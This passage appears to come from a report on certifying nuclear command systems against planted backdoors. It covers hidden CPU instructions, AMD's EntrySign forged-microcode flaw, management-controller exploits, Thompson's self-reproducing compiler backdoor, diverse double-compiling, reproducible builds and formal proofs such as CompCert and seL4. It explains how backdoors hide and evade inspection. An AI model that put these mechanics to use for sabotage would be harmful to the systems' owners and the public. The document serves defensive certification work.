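In 2021 the United States sanctioned Positive Technologies, accusing it of supporting Russian intelligence. Some of the most detailed public work on the engine came from this company, which an American certifier may have to treat as an adversary. However, anyone with the firmware can check the findings.

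### Instructions missing from the manual

Processors can also carry out instructions that their makers never published. An instruction on an ordinary PC processor can be up to 15 bytes long, which allows about 10^36 combinations, far too many to try. In 2017 the security researcher Christopher Domas wrote a program that narrowed the search. It placed each candidate at the edge of a block of memory that the processor could execute. If the processor tried to read past the edge, the instruction was longer, so the program moved it back a byte and tried again. After finding the length, the program varied only the bytes that affected how the processor interpreted the instruction. This cut the search to about 100 million candidates, which took roughly a day to test, and exposed undocumented instructions in chips from Intel, AMD and a smaller maker, VIA.

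The search shows which instructions a processor accepts, but not everything they do. A saboteur could make an ordinary addition instruction behave differently when the two numbers have secret values. The search would find the instruction where the manual lists it and report nothing wrong.

A year later Domas found that some VIA processors contained a second instruction set that could bypass the barrier between ordinary programs and the operating system. One control setting turned it on, and on some machines it was already on at startup. Domas called it a backdoor. VIA had mentioned an "alternate instruction set" for testing and debugging in its datasheet, but had not described the instructions or warned that they could bypass the barrier.

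In 2021 the researchers who had studied the Management Engine reported two undocumented instructions on Intel's low-power processors that could read and change microcode-level data. The instructions worked only in a debugging mode, which the team had reached through an earlier flaw in the engine. An ordinary attacker could not use them. But the case shows that a flaw in one hidden controller can expose the microcode as well, so a certifier can't certify each part separately.

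### Forged microcode for AMD processors

Google's security researchers disclosed in February 2025 that they could make AMD processors accept microcode patches AMD had never signed. They named the flaw EntrySign. Details had begun to leak on 21 January, when one of the researchers noticed a fix mentioned on an update page from the computer maker Asus, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*.

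AMD signs a short number computed from each patch, called a hash. This is secure only if nobody can make a different patch with the same hash. Openwall (2025) quotes Google's explanation that AMD computed the hash with CMAC, a function meant for two parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can construct a second message with the same hash. Keeping the key secret would have been hard because every processor must contain it to check patches. TechSpot reports that AMD had used an example key published by NIST, the US standards agency, since the first generation of its Zen processors, which went on sale in 2017.

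Google released a demonstration patch that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, according to the security mailing list oss-sec. The patch also marked each result as invalid, so properly written software would reject it. An attacker would omit that warning and return numbers that looked random but were predictable. A command system that made its keys from those numbers would be as exposed as one whose random-number generator contained the dopant Trojan, even though nobody had altered the silicon.

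Forged patches are also hard to find afterwards. Tom's Hardware notes that loaded microcode does not survive a restart, so if technicians unplug a suspect processor and send it to a laboratory, it will arrive without the patch. The attacker therefore has to load the patch again at each start, and an inspector has a better chance of finding whatever reloads it than the patch itself.

AMD replied that an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine. That rules out most outsiders, but not a supplier who sets up the server before delivery or a technician who maintains it. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and says that a complete fix requires new startup firmware from the server's manufacturer, not just an operating-system update. A certifier with older AMD servers therefore has to check whether their manufacturers ever supplied that firmware.

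### Attacks through management controllers

In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in a server's management controller to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used (CISA, 2025). The flaw let someone on the network skip the login of MegaRAC, a type of controller firmware. AMI supplies MegaRAC to other server makers, so the name on a server doesn't always identify who wrote its controller's code. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that the security firm had disclosed the flaw in March and that it was the first controller flaw on the list.

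In 2026, Cisco warned that a remote attacker without a login could become administrator of its controller by exploiting how it handled password changes. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. In July, Plumb (2026) reported in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* that researchers had found more than 36,000 controllers on the internet with a flaw known since 2013.

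Moore, who runs the security company runZero, presented the widest search in August. Over about a month, Moore used AI models to unpack and analyse firmware from 40 vendors. Further tests on emulated and real machines disproved most of the suspected flaws and left 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them critical or high in severity. Some were cryptographic keys identical in every unit, and one was an undocumented default key that gave full remote control.

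Moore also had eight AI models examine the same controller code and compared their results on 12 tracked flaws. The average model found nine. All eight found six of the flaws, but only one model found each of the two hardest. Code review by AI is now cheap enough for a certifier to use on every firmware version, and several models are clearly better than one. The comparison doesn't measure flaws that all eight missed, and nobody had designed these 12 to escape review.

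Several makers also checked updates badly. One product calculated a simple checksum for a settings file and then ignored the result. Another read its verification key from a file that an attacker could replace. Anyone who gets into such a controller can leave code there that survives reinstalling the operating system or changing the disks. In 2021, security researchers found one such implant, iLOBleed, in HPE controllers. It could wipe the server's disks on command, and when staff tried to upgrade the firmware, it faked the upgrade and stayed in place.

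### The unused registers in Apple's chips

In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered that someone had been spying on its employees' iPhones, a campaign it named Operation Triangulation. The attackers used malicious iMessage attachments that needed no tap from the user. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) describe how the attackers exploited several software flaws and then bypassed a hardware barrier that protects the most sensitive memory even from someone who controls the rest of the system. They wrote data, a destination address and a short check value to registers, small storage locations inside the chip that control its hardware. The chip then wrote the data to the protected address.

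Larin and colleagues found no reference to these registers in Apple's firmware, its published source code or the files that list the chip's hardware. They worked out from neighbouring addresses that the registers belonged to the graphics coprocessor. In January 2024 another researcher, Hector Martin, recognised the check value as an error-correcting code of the kind that memory circuits use. This suggested that the function gave direct access to the chip's cache, its fast temporary memory, probably for testing.

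Nobody has explained how the attackers learned to use the registers. They could have worked out the check value's lookup table by trial and error, but they also needed to know which registers to use, for what and in which order. Larin and colleagues thought Apple might once have revealed these details by mistake in a software release. Kaspersky (2023) says it reported the problem to Apple, which then fixed it. The fix makes the operating system block access to the registers, which are still in the silicon.

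A certifier who read every line of Apple's software would not have found the registers, because they were visible only in the hardware design or in the attackers' code.

### Telling a mistake from a plant

In June 2023, months before Kaspersky published details of the registers, Russia's security service accused Apple of working with the NSA. Apple replied that it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor in a product. The evidence is consistent with either a leaked test function or one that somebody passed to an intelligence agency.

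The Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body, made a similar accusation against Intel in October 2024. It described the Management Engine as a backdoor and claimed that the NSA used the hidden setting to protect its own machines while everyone else's stayed exposed. It also called for a government security review of Intel's products. Intel's Chinese arm replied that it obeyed the law wherever it did business, put product safety and quality first, and would talk to the authorities.

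The association drew on published research, and its best evidence is the hidden setting, which shows that a customer connected with an American security programme wanted the engine off. But a cautious agency might want that without knowing of any backdoor, because the engine is a large program that the agency can't read and that has access to almost everything. A critical flaw in the engine's remote-management feature had come to light earlier in 2017.

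AMD's example key is just as hard to interpret. An error that any hurried engineer might make would give a saboteur excellent deniability. But a state that wanted private access would have had good reason to avoid a key that its rivals could look up. This makes a mistake more likely but doesn't rule out sabotage.

If planted backdoors look like ordinary mistakes, examining the code can't tell them apart. Suppose, for illustration, that one serious flaw in 100 is planted, and that each flaw's chance is independent of the others. The probability that at least one of Moore's 23 critical or high-severity findings was planted would then be about 21 per cent, and no test on the firmware could identify which. Design records and the history of who changed the code might reveal it, but those belong to the maker.

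Some functions give an outsider control even though nobody has hidden them. In slides for a DEF CON talk, Moore described remote management as "the official backdoors for important systems". As with the ProASIC3, the maker's motive hardly affects the risk of leaving such a function switched on, but it does affect whether the maker's patches can be trusted. A patch should fix a flaw that was a mistake, but if the maker planted the flaw, the patch may contain a replacement, and the maker's other products are suspect too.

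### Disable, isolate, replace or accept

Disabling hidden controllers removes the most code for the least effort. An owner can turn off most of Intel's Management Engine with an undocumented setting and can buy boards without a management controller. The built-in microcode and the code that starts the processor remain active and unexamined.

Isolation means cutting a controller off from anyone who might send it a command. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* advises owners to restrict management access to trusted addresses and keep it off the internet. Unplugging the management cable may not be enough, because on many boards the controller can also use the server's main network port, and a command can switch it between the two ports. Software with full control of the server can also reach some controllers from inside the machine. Closed networks offer only partial protection. When Moore included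 the new flaws, attackers could exploit 29 per cent of devices in a sample of corporate networks without a password, compared with 23 per cent on the public internet. Isolation also can't stop a backdoor that activates at a set time, or one whose trigger arrives in the data the server has to process.

Owners can replace the controller's firmware with OpenBMC, an open-source alternative. Reviewers can then read the code, build it themselves and compare the result with what is on the chip, which the Air Force's software criteria would favour. Open code can still have flaws, and in September *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical ones that let attackers bypass OpenBMC's login. The controller chip itself also stays closed. Some of these chips have hardware bridges that let the server read and write all of the controller's memory unless the firmware switches them off.

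Replacing the main processor with a simple chip that has no management engine or patchable microcode goes further, because it leaves fewer places to hide a backdoor. The certifier still has to trust the chip's designers and the compiler. The chip will also be slow, and software for Intel and AMD processors won't run on it without being rebuilt. Pearson's employer sells computers with open firmware built around IBM processors, which are faster than the simple chip but too large to inspect fully.

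An owner who accepts the commercial parts can at least control exactly which firmware and microcode versions go into service. Technicians should read the firmware directly from its storage chip and compare it, bit for bit, with the maker's file, because a compromised controller can report a false version number. This catches changes made after the firmware left the maker, but not a backdoor in the maker's file or in permanent memory that nobody can read out. Refusing a later update leaves known flaws in place, but installing it puts new code that the owner may not be able to read into an already certified system.

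## Checking that a compiler adds nothing to the program

Replacing a controller's closed firmware with open code lets reviewers read the source, but the controller runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Thompson's doctored compiler keeps its backdoor even when its owner rebuilds it from clean source.

### How clean source code becomes a doctored program

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the problem in 1974, in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. The Multics developers had written their compiler in the language it translated, so they used each version to build the next. Karger and Schell pointed out that a backdoor in the compiler could copy itself into each new version. Their evaluation inspired Ken Thompson, who had a working example for Unix by June 1975. Thompson explained the method, now known as the trusting trust attack,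 in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1983 lecture published the next year.

The attacker starts with a program that prints its own source code. The program stores its text in a string with a placeholder in the middle, then prints the string with the placeholder replaced by a copy of the string.

The attacker then edits the compiler's source code so that the compiler recognises the login program and adds a secret password while translating it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this edit, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both edits while translating it. The inserted code has to contain a full copy of itself, so the attack needs a self-reproducing program.

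The attacker compiles the edited source once, installs the result as the system's compiler and puts the original source back. From then on, the installed compiler adds the password whenever it compiles the login program and adds both edits whenever it compiles a new compiler, although no source file contains the password or the edits.

Honest compilers pass information to later versions in the same way. The author of an early C compiler has to write down that \n, the symbol for a new line, stands for character number 10. Later versions can define \n simply as \n, because the compiler that builds them already contains the number.

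For *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), Russ Cox got the original backdoor code from Thompson and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix system. The code was 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script, and enlarged the compiler from 10,724 bytes to 12,918. Cox installed the doctored compiler, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

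The backdoor also got past two natural checks. The added code did nothing when a programmer told the compiler to print the source text after its first stage of processing, so the printout didn't show it. Once Cox had compiled the clean source with the doctored compiler, the resulting compiler reproduced itself bit for bit from the same source. An owner who rebuilt the compiler and compared the copies would have concluded that it matched its source.

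Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and accounts differ on how it ended. According to Cox, the group noticed that the compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in Thompson's code, and eventually got back to a clean version. Thompson said in 2023 that the group had broken the backdoor by accident without learning what it was. Either way, the attack failed because of a bug that the version Cox ran doesn't have.

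Attackers have since infected real compilers. In 2009 a virus called Induc altered the compiler of Delphi, a commercial programming tool, on the machines it reached, and every program that compiler then produced carried the virus. In 2015 altered copies of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps, circulated on Chinese file-sharing sites. Apps built with them, including a version of the messaging app WeChat, contained malicious code known as XcodeGhost. The Air Force's rule of buying compilers blind would not have helped against either attack, because neither targeted a particular customer.

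XcodeGhost was much cruder than Thompson's attack, and developers could have avoided it by comparing their copy of Xcode with Apple's. But Thompson's method still works. Skrimstad, whose thesis discusses both infections, built a self-reproducing backdoor for the Go compiler, which is modern and widely used in industry.

### Compiling the compiler twice

A doctored compiler can reproduce itself exactly, so the inspector needs a second compiler that doesn't descend from it. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a way to use one. The programmer Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short message in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation.

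Call the suspect compiler A and its source code s, and suppose its makers say they built A by compiling s with A itself. T is an unrelated compiler for the same language. The inspector then does the following:

1. Compile s with A. The result should be A again. If it isn't, the inspector has not reproduced the makers' build conditions and should sort that out first.
2. Compile s with T. Call the result X.
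3. Compile s with X. Call the result Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A will contain different machine code, because T and A translate source code in different ways. But if nothing was added to A, both do what s specifies, so they should produce the same output from the same input. A compiles s into A, so X should too, which means that Y and A should be identical.

If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T doesn't, T translates s faithfully, so neither X nor Y has a backdoor. For the 1975 compiler, Y would be 10,724 bytes long and A would be 12,918.

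The method doesn't assume that two different compilers produce the same machine code, though Wheeler notes that people often think it does. The inspector never compares X with A. T can even produce code for a different kind of processor. T can also be slow and limited, since it only has to compile one program correctly.

The method works only if T interprets everything in s as A's makers intended and the compiler that s describes is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. The machines that run the test, the program that compares the files and the tools that fetched them must also contain nothing that changes the result. If the makers built A with an earlier compiler P, the inspector has to compile P's source with T and then use the result to compile A's source.

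Wheeler proved, with the help of an automated theorem prover, that a match under these conditions means A's machine code corresponds to its source code. The source code could still be harmful, so reviewers have to read it, but they no longer have to read the machine code. In 2016 programmers discovered that an update to Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 was quietly adding code to their programs to report usage data. Wheeler gives this as an example of what the method would not typically detect.

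### Trials on four compilers

Wheeler tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler; two small Lisp compilers, one of them doctored; and the C compiler in GCC, the collection used to build most Linux systems.

| Compiler tested | Second compiler (T) | First comparison | Cause of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcc 0.9.22 | GCC 3.4.3 | Mismatch | A bug in tcc and two bytes it never set |
| Lisp, clean | GNU CLISP | Match | |
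| Lisp, doctored | GNU CLISP | Mismatch | The planted backdoor |
| GCC 3.0.4 | Intel C++ 11.0 | Mismatch | Build instructions that reused an old library |

Both tcc problems were accidental. The bug made tcc produce incorrect code for one kind of comparison involving certain values, but when tcc compiled itself, the only effect was that some instructions were longer than necessary. The unset bytes, which are harmless in normal use, appeared because tcc stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces and left whatever was already in the other two bytes. After Wheeler corrected both problems, the files matched exactly.

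Wolfgang Goerigk, a German computer scientist, had written the Lisp compilers to study Thompson's attack. Each could reproduce itself from the clean source. Both correctly compiled a program that calculates factorials, but they differed when they compiled a login program. Wheeler's test matched the clean compiler and rejected the doctored one, and a listing of the differences pointed to the login program. This was the only trial with a real backdoor, and the compiler was small enough for a person to read the differences.

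GCC took much longer. The last stage of its build copied in a library from the stage before, although the documentation said that a full build recompiled everything. The finished compiler was therefore a mixture of two compilers' output. After Wheeler changed the build instructions to recompile the library, the results matched.

Three of the four first comparisons failed, but sabotage caused only one of the failures. A certifier has to trace every mismatch, which may take weeks on a large compiler. If the certifier dismissed one as a build problem, sabotage could easily go undetected.

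The trials were also easier than a real inspection. Wheeler had first built tcc with GCC and then used GCC as T, so any backdoor that GCC adds to tcc would have appeared on both sides of the comparison. In the GCC trial, the second compiler came from a different company, but Wheeler tested a copy of GCC that he had built specially. Attempts to reproduce the copy shipped with Fedora, a widely used version of Linux, had failed because Fedora hadn't recorded everything needed to rebuild it. Wheeler could not easily use three newer versions of GCC because Intel's compiler reported errors in their source code.

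A nuclear programme could avoid some of this by making the build records a condition of purchase. Wheeler suggests that governments require the source code and build instructions for any compiler they use on critical software, and that the source be code a second compiler can compile. The method can't be used on a compiler whose maker refuses to share its source.

### Does the trust only move to the second compiler?

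paulj (2010), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, objected in *Security in the 20-teens* that the method still needs at least one compiler free of the backdoor. Thompson's moral was that you can't trust code you didn't write yourself, and paulj thought that an inspector who relies on T is back in the position Thompson described.

Wheeler replied in the same discussion that T may contain bugs and backdoors, as long as none of them changes the result when T compiles s. To get past the test, the attacker has to make T add to X exactly the backdoor that A contains. The inspector chooses T, and can do so after the attack. If the inspector repeats the test with ten different compilers in place of T, the attacker must have doctored all ten in the same way to escape detection.

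Wheeler's argument is stronger in practice, but ten compilers provide ten checks only if they are independent. If a single intelligence service has infiltrated all ten projects, the extra checks add little, just as with chip examinations that share a blind spot. paulj similarly noted that few people write compilers, and someone who planted a backdoor in A might later take a job on T without having to break in.

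Another participant in the discussion suggested getting round this by using a compiler much older than A, since a program from the early 1990s is unlikely to contain code that recognises a compiler nobody had written yet. The inspector would need to be sure that the copy is really that old, as paulj pointed out, and an old compiler may not be able to handle modern source code.

A certifier could also commission a compiler solely for this check and keep it secret, as the Air Force does with its cross-check test procedures. An attacker can't doctor a compiler without knowing that it exists. Writing a compiler used to be expensive, but in February 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of its AI agents had written a C compiler able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An AI-written T would be cheap and new, but it would not be independent of A if the same model had written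 parts of A. Somebody would also have to compile T with an existing compiler. To corrupt T, a backdoor in that compiler would have to recognise a program its designer had never seen, which is difficult.

### Rebuilding everything else

Checking the compiler doesn't show that the supplier used it. Even if the supplier did, someone who controls its build server can swap in altered machine code after the compiler has finished.

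The defence is a reproducible build, which means that anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical files (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). Several parties can then rebuild a program separately and compare their copies with the supplier's. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) says the aim is to let third parties reach a consensus on whether somebody has compromised a build.

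Most programs aren't reproducible at first. Compilers and packaging tools record the build time, folder or username, so two untampered builds of the same source produce different files. Cox found a small example of this in Thompson's code, where two copies of the compiler differed only because each contained the name of its source file.

Debian, a free operating system put together by volunteers, has the longest published record. Its first mass rebuild, in September 2013, could reproduce only 24 per cent of packages, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). Fixes to a few common tools raised this to 67 per cent by January 2014. Debian now also runs a stricter test, which tries to recreate the exact files that users download. Levsen reported these results in May 2026 for ordinary Intel and AMD computers:

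| Part of Debian | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Current stable release (trixie) | 95.6% | 803 |
| Security updates to trixie | 82.7% | 15 |
| Next release, in preparation (forky) | 97.2% | 512 |

The security updates scored worst, although there are few of them. They matter to a certifier because they are the changes most likely to be rushed into an already certified system.

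A high percentage of reproducible packages across all of Debian is also less useful than knowing which packages on one machine are reproducible. Levsen's example is a computer with 2,268 packages, of which 60 were not reproducible. A saboteur who had studied the results would put the backdoor in one of those 60. A command terminal should have far fewer packages, so its owner could reasonably insist on reproducing all of them.

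Debian has started to enforce the practice. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that new packages that can't be reproduced, and existing packages that had stopped being reproducible, would no longer move into the next release. Levsen says that exceptions are available on request and that older packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now.

A rebuild can be trusted only as far as whoever performs it. Levsen counted five or six independent rebuilding services for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, and asked the audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in Levsen. A certifier has even more reason than that audience to run a private rebuilding service.

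But every rebuilder uses the compiler that the build instructions specify, so rebuilding has the same weakness as the Air Force's bit-for-bit comparison. Reproducible builds protect against a tampered build server but need diverse double-compiling, or something like it, to protect against a tampered compiler.

### Starting from 357 bytes

The other way to deal with a doctored ancestor is to rebuild the compiler without relying on an existing copy of it. Cox explains that Go's developers build each version of the Go compiler with an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to Go 1.4, which they wrote in C. Since no version has to compile itself, anyone can repeat the chain from the beginning. The C compiler that builds Go 1.4 could still be doctored.

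The check has to start from a program made without any compiler. *Bootstrapping a C compiler* (2018) sketches how to do this. A person writes a tiny program directly in machine code, which only turns typed hexadecimal digits into bytes. The person uses it to enter a slightly more capable program, uses that to build a simple assembler, which translates short written instructions into machine code, and continues up to a C compiler.

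The stage0 project has built compilers up from a program small enough to check by hand. In 2023 GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, announced that it could build its software from a starting program of 357 bytes. A person could check those 714 hexadecimal digits against the processor's manual in an afternoon. A related project, live-bootstrap, builds a modern GCC from a similar starting program and avoids source files generated by other programs.

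The tiny seed is the start of a chain of many old compilers and tools, each with its own source code, and a backdoor in the source of any of them could reach everything built afterwards. Running the chain also normally requires an existing operating system. Live-bootstrap can replace that with a small starting program of its own, but it still needs the startup firmware and the processor.

A certifier can use both methods. A compiler built up from the seed makes a good T, because its history is short and open to inspection. Wheeler lists GNU Mes, a small compiler project that Guix uses in its chain, as a practical application of double-compiling.

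### Backdoors in the source, and underneath the program

If the backdoor is in the source code, every honest compiler will translate it and every rebuild will match. In 2003 an attacker tried this by adding two lines to a copy of the Linux kernel that used "=" where a reader would expect "==". The code therefore changed a value instead of comparing two, which created a backdoor. The project's record-keeping tools flagged the discrepancy, and developers quickly recognised the attempt.

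Other backdoors have lasted longer. From 1994 the InterBase database contained an account with a fixed name and password that gave complete control. Its maker published the source code in July 2000, and outside developers found the account in less than six months. InterBase's founder thought a programmer had added it so that one part of the database could communicate with another. In 2024 a maintainer of XZ, a compression library, hid a backdoor in the files of an official release. Debian's test versions included it for several weeks, and rebuilding from the same release files would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

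An attacker can also make the source look clean at each inspection. Suppose a certifier checks version 1 of a compiler and later version 3. The attacker adds a self-reproducing backdoor to the source of version 2, then removes the added lines from the source of version 3, which the makers build with version 2. The machine code of version 3 then contains the backdoor, although its source is clean. Double-compiling version 3 from its source with an unrelated T would expose this, but a certifier who relied on the test of version 1 and read only the source changes since then would miss it. Wheeler advises repeating the test for every release before anyone uses that release to compile anything.

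The machine that runs the test can also interfere with it. A doctored operating system could supply a clean copy of the compiler when a program reads the file, but run a different copy when someone compiles with it. The inspector can avoid this by shutting the machine down and reading its disk from another computer. Wheeler also suggests treating the linker (which joins compiled pieces into one program), the libraries and even the operating system as part of the compiler, and double-compiling them all. This requires much more source code but leaves fewer places to hide a backdoor.

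Running the test on several machines with different processors makes it unlikely that a processor has corrupted the comparison, but it doesn't test the processor in the command terminal. A backdoor in that chip or its microcode could change what a correctly compiled program does, even though the program's file would still match in every rebuild.

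## Using compilers and kernels with mathematical proofs

Double-compiling can show that a compiler's machine code matches its source, but someone still has to read the source and recognise anything harmful in it. Formal verification replaces much of that reading with a mathematical proof. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and prove that the program meets it on every possible input. A program called a proof checker verifies each step, so the certifier doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

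A proof about the message checker would treat the incoming code as an unknown x and show that the answer is right whatever x is. This would cover all 2^64 codes, which are too many to test one by one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2023), which designs American warheads, wrote that testing can't guarantee the always/never requirements and that engineers have to reason about them mathematically.

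### What three proofs guarantee

CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language with a mathematically proved theorem, which Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) set out in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. If CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program never does anything whose result C leaves undefined, then the compiled code has the same observable behaviour as the source, meaning the same exchanges with the outside world. Reading past the end of an array is undefined, for example, so a program that does so loses the guarantee.

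CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate forms. Its developers proved for each stage that the output behaves as the input allows, then combined these proofs to cover the whole series. In some difficult steps, such as choosing which values to hold in the processor's registers, an unproved program produces an answer and proved code checks it.

The theorem covers only the translation, so it rules out a secret password added by CompCert but not one already in the source.

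The developers of CakeML, a compiler for a language of the same name, proved that its translation is correct down to machine code. They also ran the compiler on its own source inside the theorem prover, which produced the compiler's machine code and a proof that this code does what the source describes. Because no existing compiler did this translation, a compromised earlier compiler could not insert Thompson's backdoor. However, the theorem prover is itself a compiled program, and a backdoor in it could make it accept a false proof.

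seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which program may use which memory and devices. It has roughly 10,000 lines of C, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how its developers first proved that the C code matches an abstract specification and later extended the proof to the compiled binary. Other proofs show that a program can't alter or read another program's data unless the system's security policy permits it.

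The seL4 team compiles the kernel with GCC and then proves that the resulting binary matches the C source. According to Monniaux and Boulmé, Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, prefers this to using CompCert because the two projects use different logics and may interpret C differently. The team also doesn't need to trust GCC, because if a doctored version added a backdoor to the kernel, the binary would no longer match the source and the proof would fail.

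### Random tests of a proved compiler

*Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (Regehr, Yang and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with randomly generated programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since a difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

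The mistranslations that testers found in CompCert all came from parts its developers had not proved correct. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent on testing, it was the only compiler in which the testers could no longer find such errors.

That result has limits, since a random tester may stop finding bugs only because it never generates the programs that would expose the remaining ones (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020). The same tool seemed to have found all the bugs in GCC and another compiler, LLVM, until other methods found many more. Random programs would also almost certainly fail to trigger a backdoor that activates only when the compiler processes one particular login program.

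The pattern still held, however, when Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed CompCert's known bugs 11 years later. None was in the proved parts, and most were in the last stage, which writes out assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions. One variant of CompCert printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which gives the opposite result. The mistake affected only a rare expression, and random testing found it.

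### Six weeks with a helicopter

The best-known attack on verified software took place in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The air project cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

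DARPA hired professional hackers from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS. They assessed the vehicles before the work began, Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. At that point they could have taken over the helicopter almost as easily as breaking into a home Wi-Fi network, according to a magazine report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a demonstration in which hackers got into an unprotected quadcopter through an unpatched flaw in its video camera, overwrote the encryption keys and flew the aircraft back to their own base.

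The engineers then rebuilt the critical software and used seL4 to separate it from the rest. The hackers had six weeks with the new version and more access to its network than a real attacker could expect. They were allowed to start inside one of its less important compartments, but they could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. As of May 2016 they had not broken into anything the programme had built, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016). In 2021 DARPA invited attendees at the DEF CON hacker conference to attack the quadcopter, and Gernot Heiser (2021) reported that they also failed.

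Much of the software on these aircraft had no proof. The experiment worked because the kernel contained the damage when an attacker took over an unproved part. But the hackers attacked finished vehicles and did not act as dishonest suppliers. Their failure is good evidence that seL4 confines intruders, but much weaker evidence that it protects against a backdoor planted in the processor it runs on.

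### What the proofs take for granted

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct and uncompromised for a security claim to hold. CompCert's is larger than the word "proved" suggests.

| What the proof takes for granted | How it could fail | What a certifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| The specification, including the meaning of C | It omits something, or differs from what the programmer meant | Read it, and test it against real programs |
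| The proof checker | A bug lets it accept a false proof | Repeat the proof in a different checker |
| The compiler that builds CompCert itself | A doctored copy adds a backdoor | Double-compile it |
| The unproved last stage, the assembler and the linker | They write the wrong instructions | Compare the finished program with CompCert's own output |
| The processor | It behaves differently from its mathematical model | Run conformance tests, which can miss a hidden trigger |

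The compiler in the third row is for OCaml. CompCert's proved code can't run until an automatic tool converts it into OCaml, so a Thompson-style backdoor in the OCaml compiler could insert malicious code into CompCert without affecting any proof.

CompCert's proof checker, Rocq (formerly called Coq), has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it very unlikely that someone would accidentally exploit such a bug without noticing. They also assume that CompCert's designers wouldn't exploit one deliberately. That assumption is reasonable for a well-known academic project, but a nuclear certifier can't make it about every supplier who delivers a proof.

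Proofs about software also depend on a model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official mathematical description of the RISC-V processor family, which allowed one processor core to accidentally restore memory access that another core had just withdrawn. They also ran 77 small test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences from their own model of the whole computer. Most were harmless, but some made them revise the model and redo proofs. These tests can reveal unintended mismatches between the model and the hardware, but not an undocumented processor function that waits for a secret value.

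The seL4 proof leaves out direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor. A server's management controller with that ability could alter a proved kernel at runtime without making any theorem about the kernel false.

### What a correct program may still do

Even if all these assumptions hold, a proof excludes only what the specification forbids. If the specification for the message checker only requires it to output "valid" whenever the code is correct, a checker that also accepts the saboteur's secret code satisfies it. The specification must also forbid "valid" when the code is incorrect. A reviewer could easily overlook the missing condition, and the proof checker would accept a proof for either version of the specification.

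Timing is a more common gap. Suppose the program compares the eight bytes of a code one at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can measure the response time can work out the bytes in order, with at most 256 attempts for each. Finding the whole code then takes at most 2,048 attempts instead of up to 2^64, even though the program always gives the right answer.

CompCert's theorem doesn't cover how long a program takes to run, so the compiled code could leak secrets through timing even if the programmer wrote the source to avoid it. Similarly, seL4's proof that programs can't read each other's secrets doesn't cover what one program can infer from another's timing.

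A specification can also cover only the "never" half of the always/never rule. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching, produces only permitted outputs. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print that or certain error messages. But their theorem doesn't require any output, so a kernel that froze on a secret signal could still satisfy it. In a command terminal, such a freeze could stop a launch order. Their proof also doesn't rule out leaks between programs.

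### Reactor controls and weapon controls

Civil nuclear engineers already use CompCert where a failure could be dangerous. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the French company Framatome uses it to build software that shuts reactors down. Control engineers draw the software as a diagram of standard blocks joined by lines. One program turns the diagram into C, and a second program, which shares no code with the first, checks that every block and connection in the C matches the diagram. CompCert compiles the C only after this check, and engineers may not intervene at any point.

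Framatome avoids CompCert's unproved extensions. An earlier nuclear project also checked the finished program against CompCert's internal version of the assembly code, in case the assembler or linker had introduced an error.

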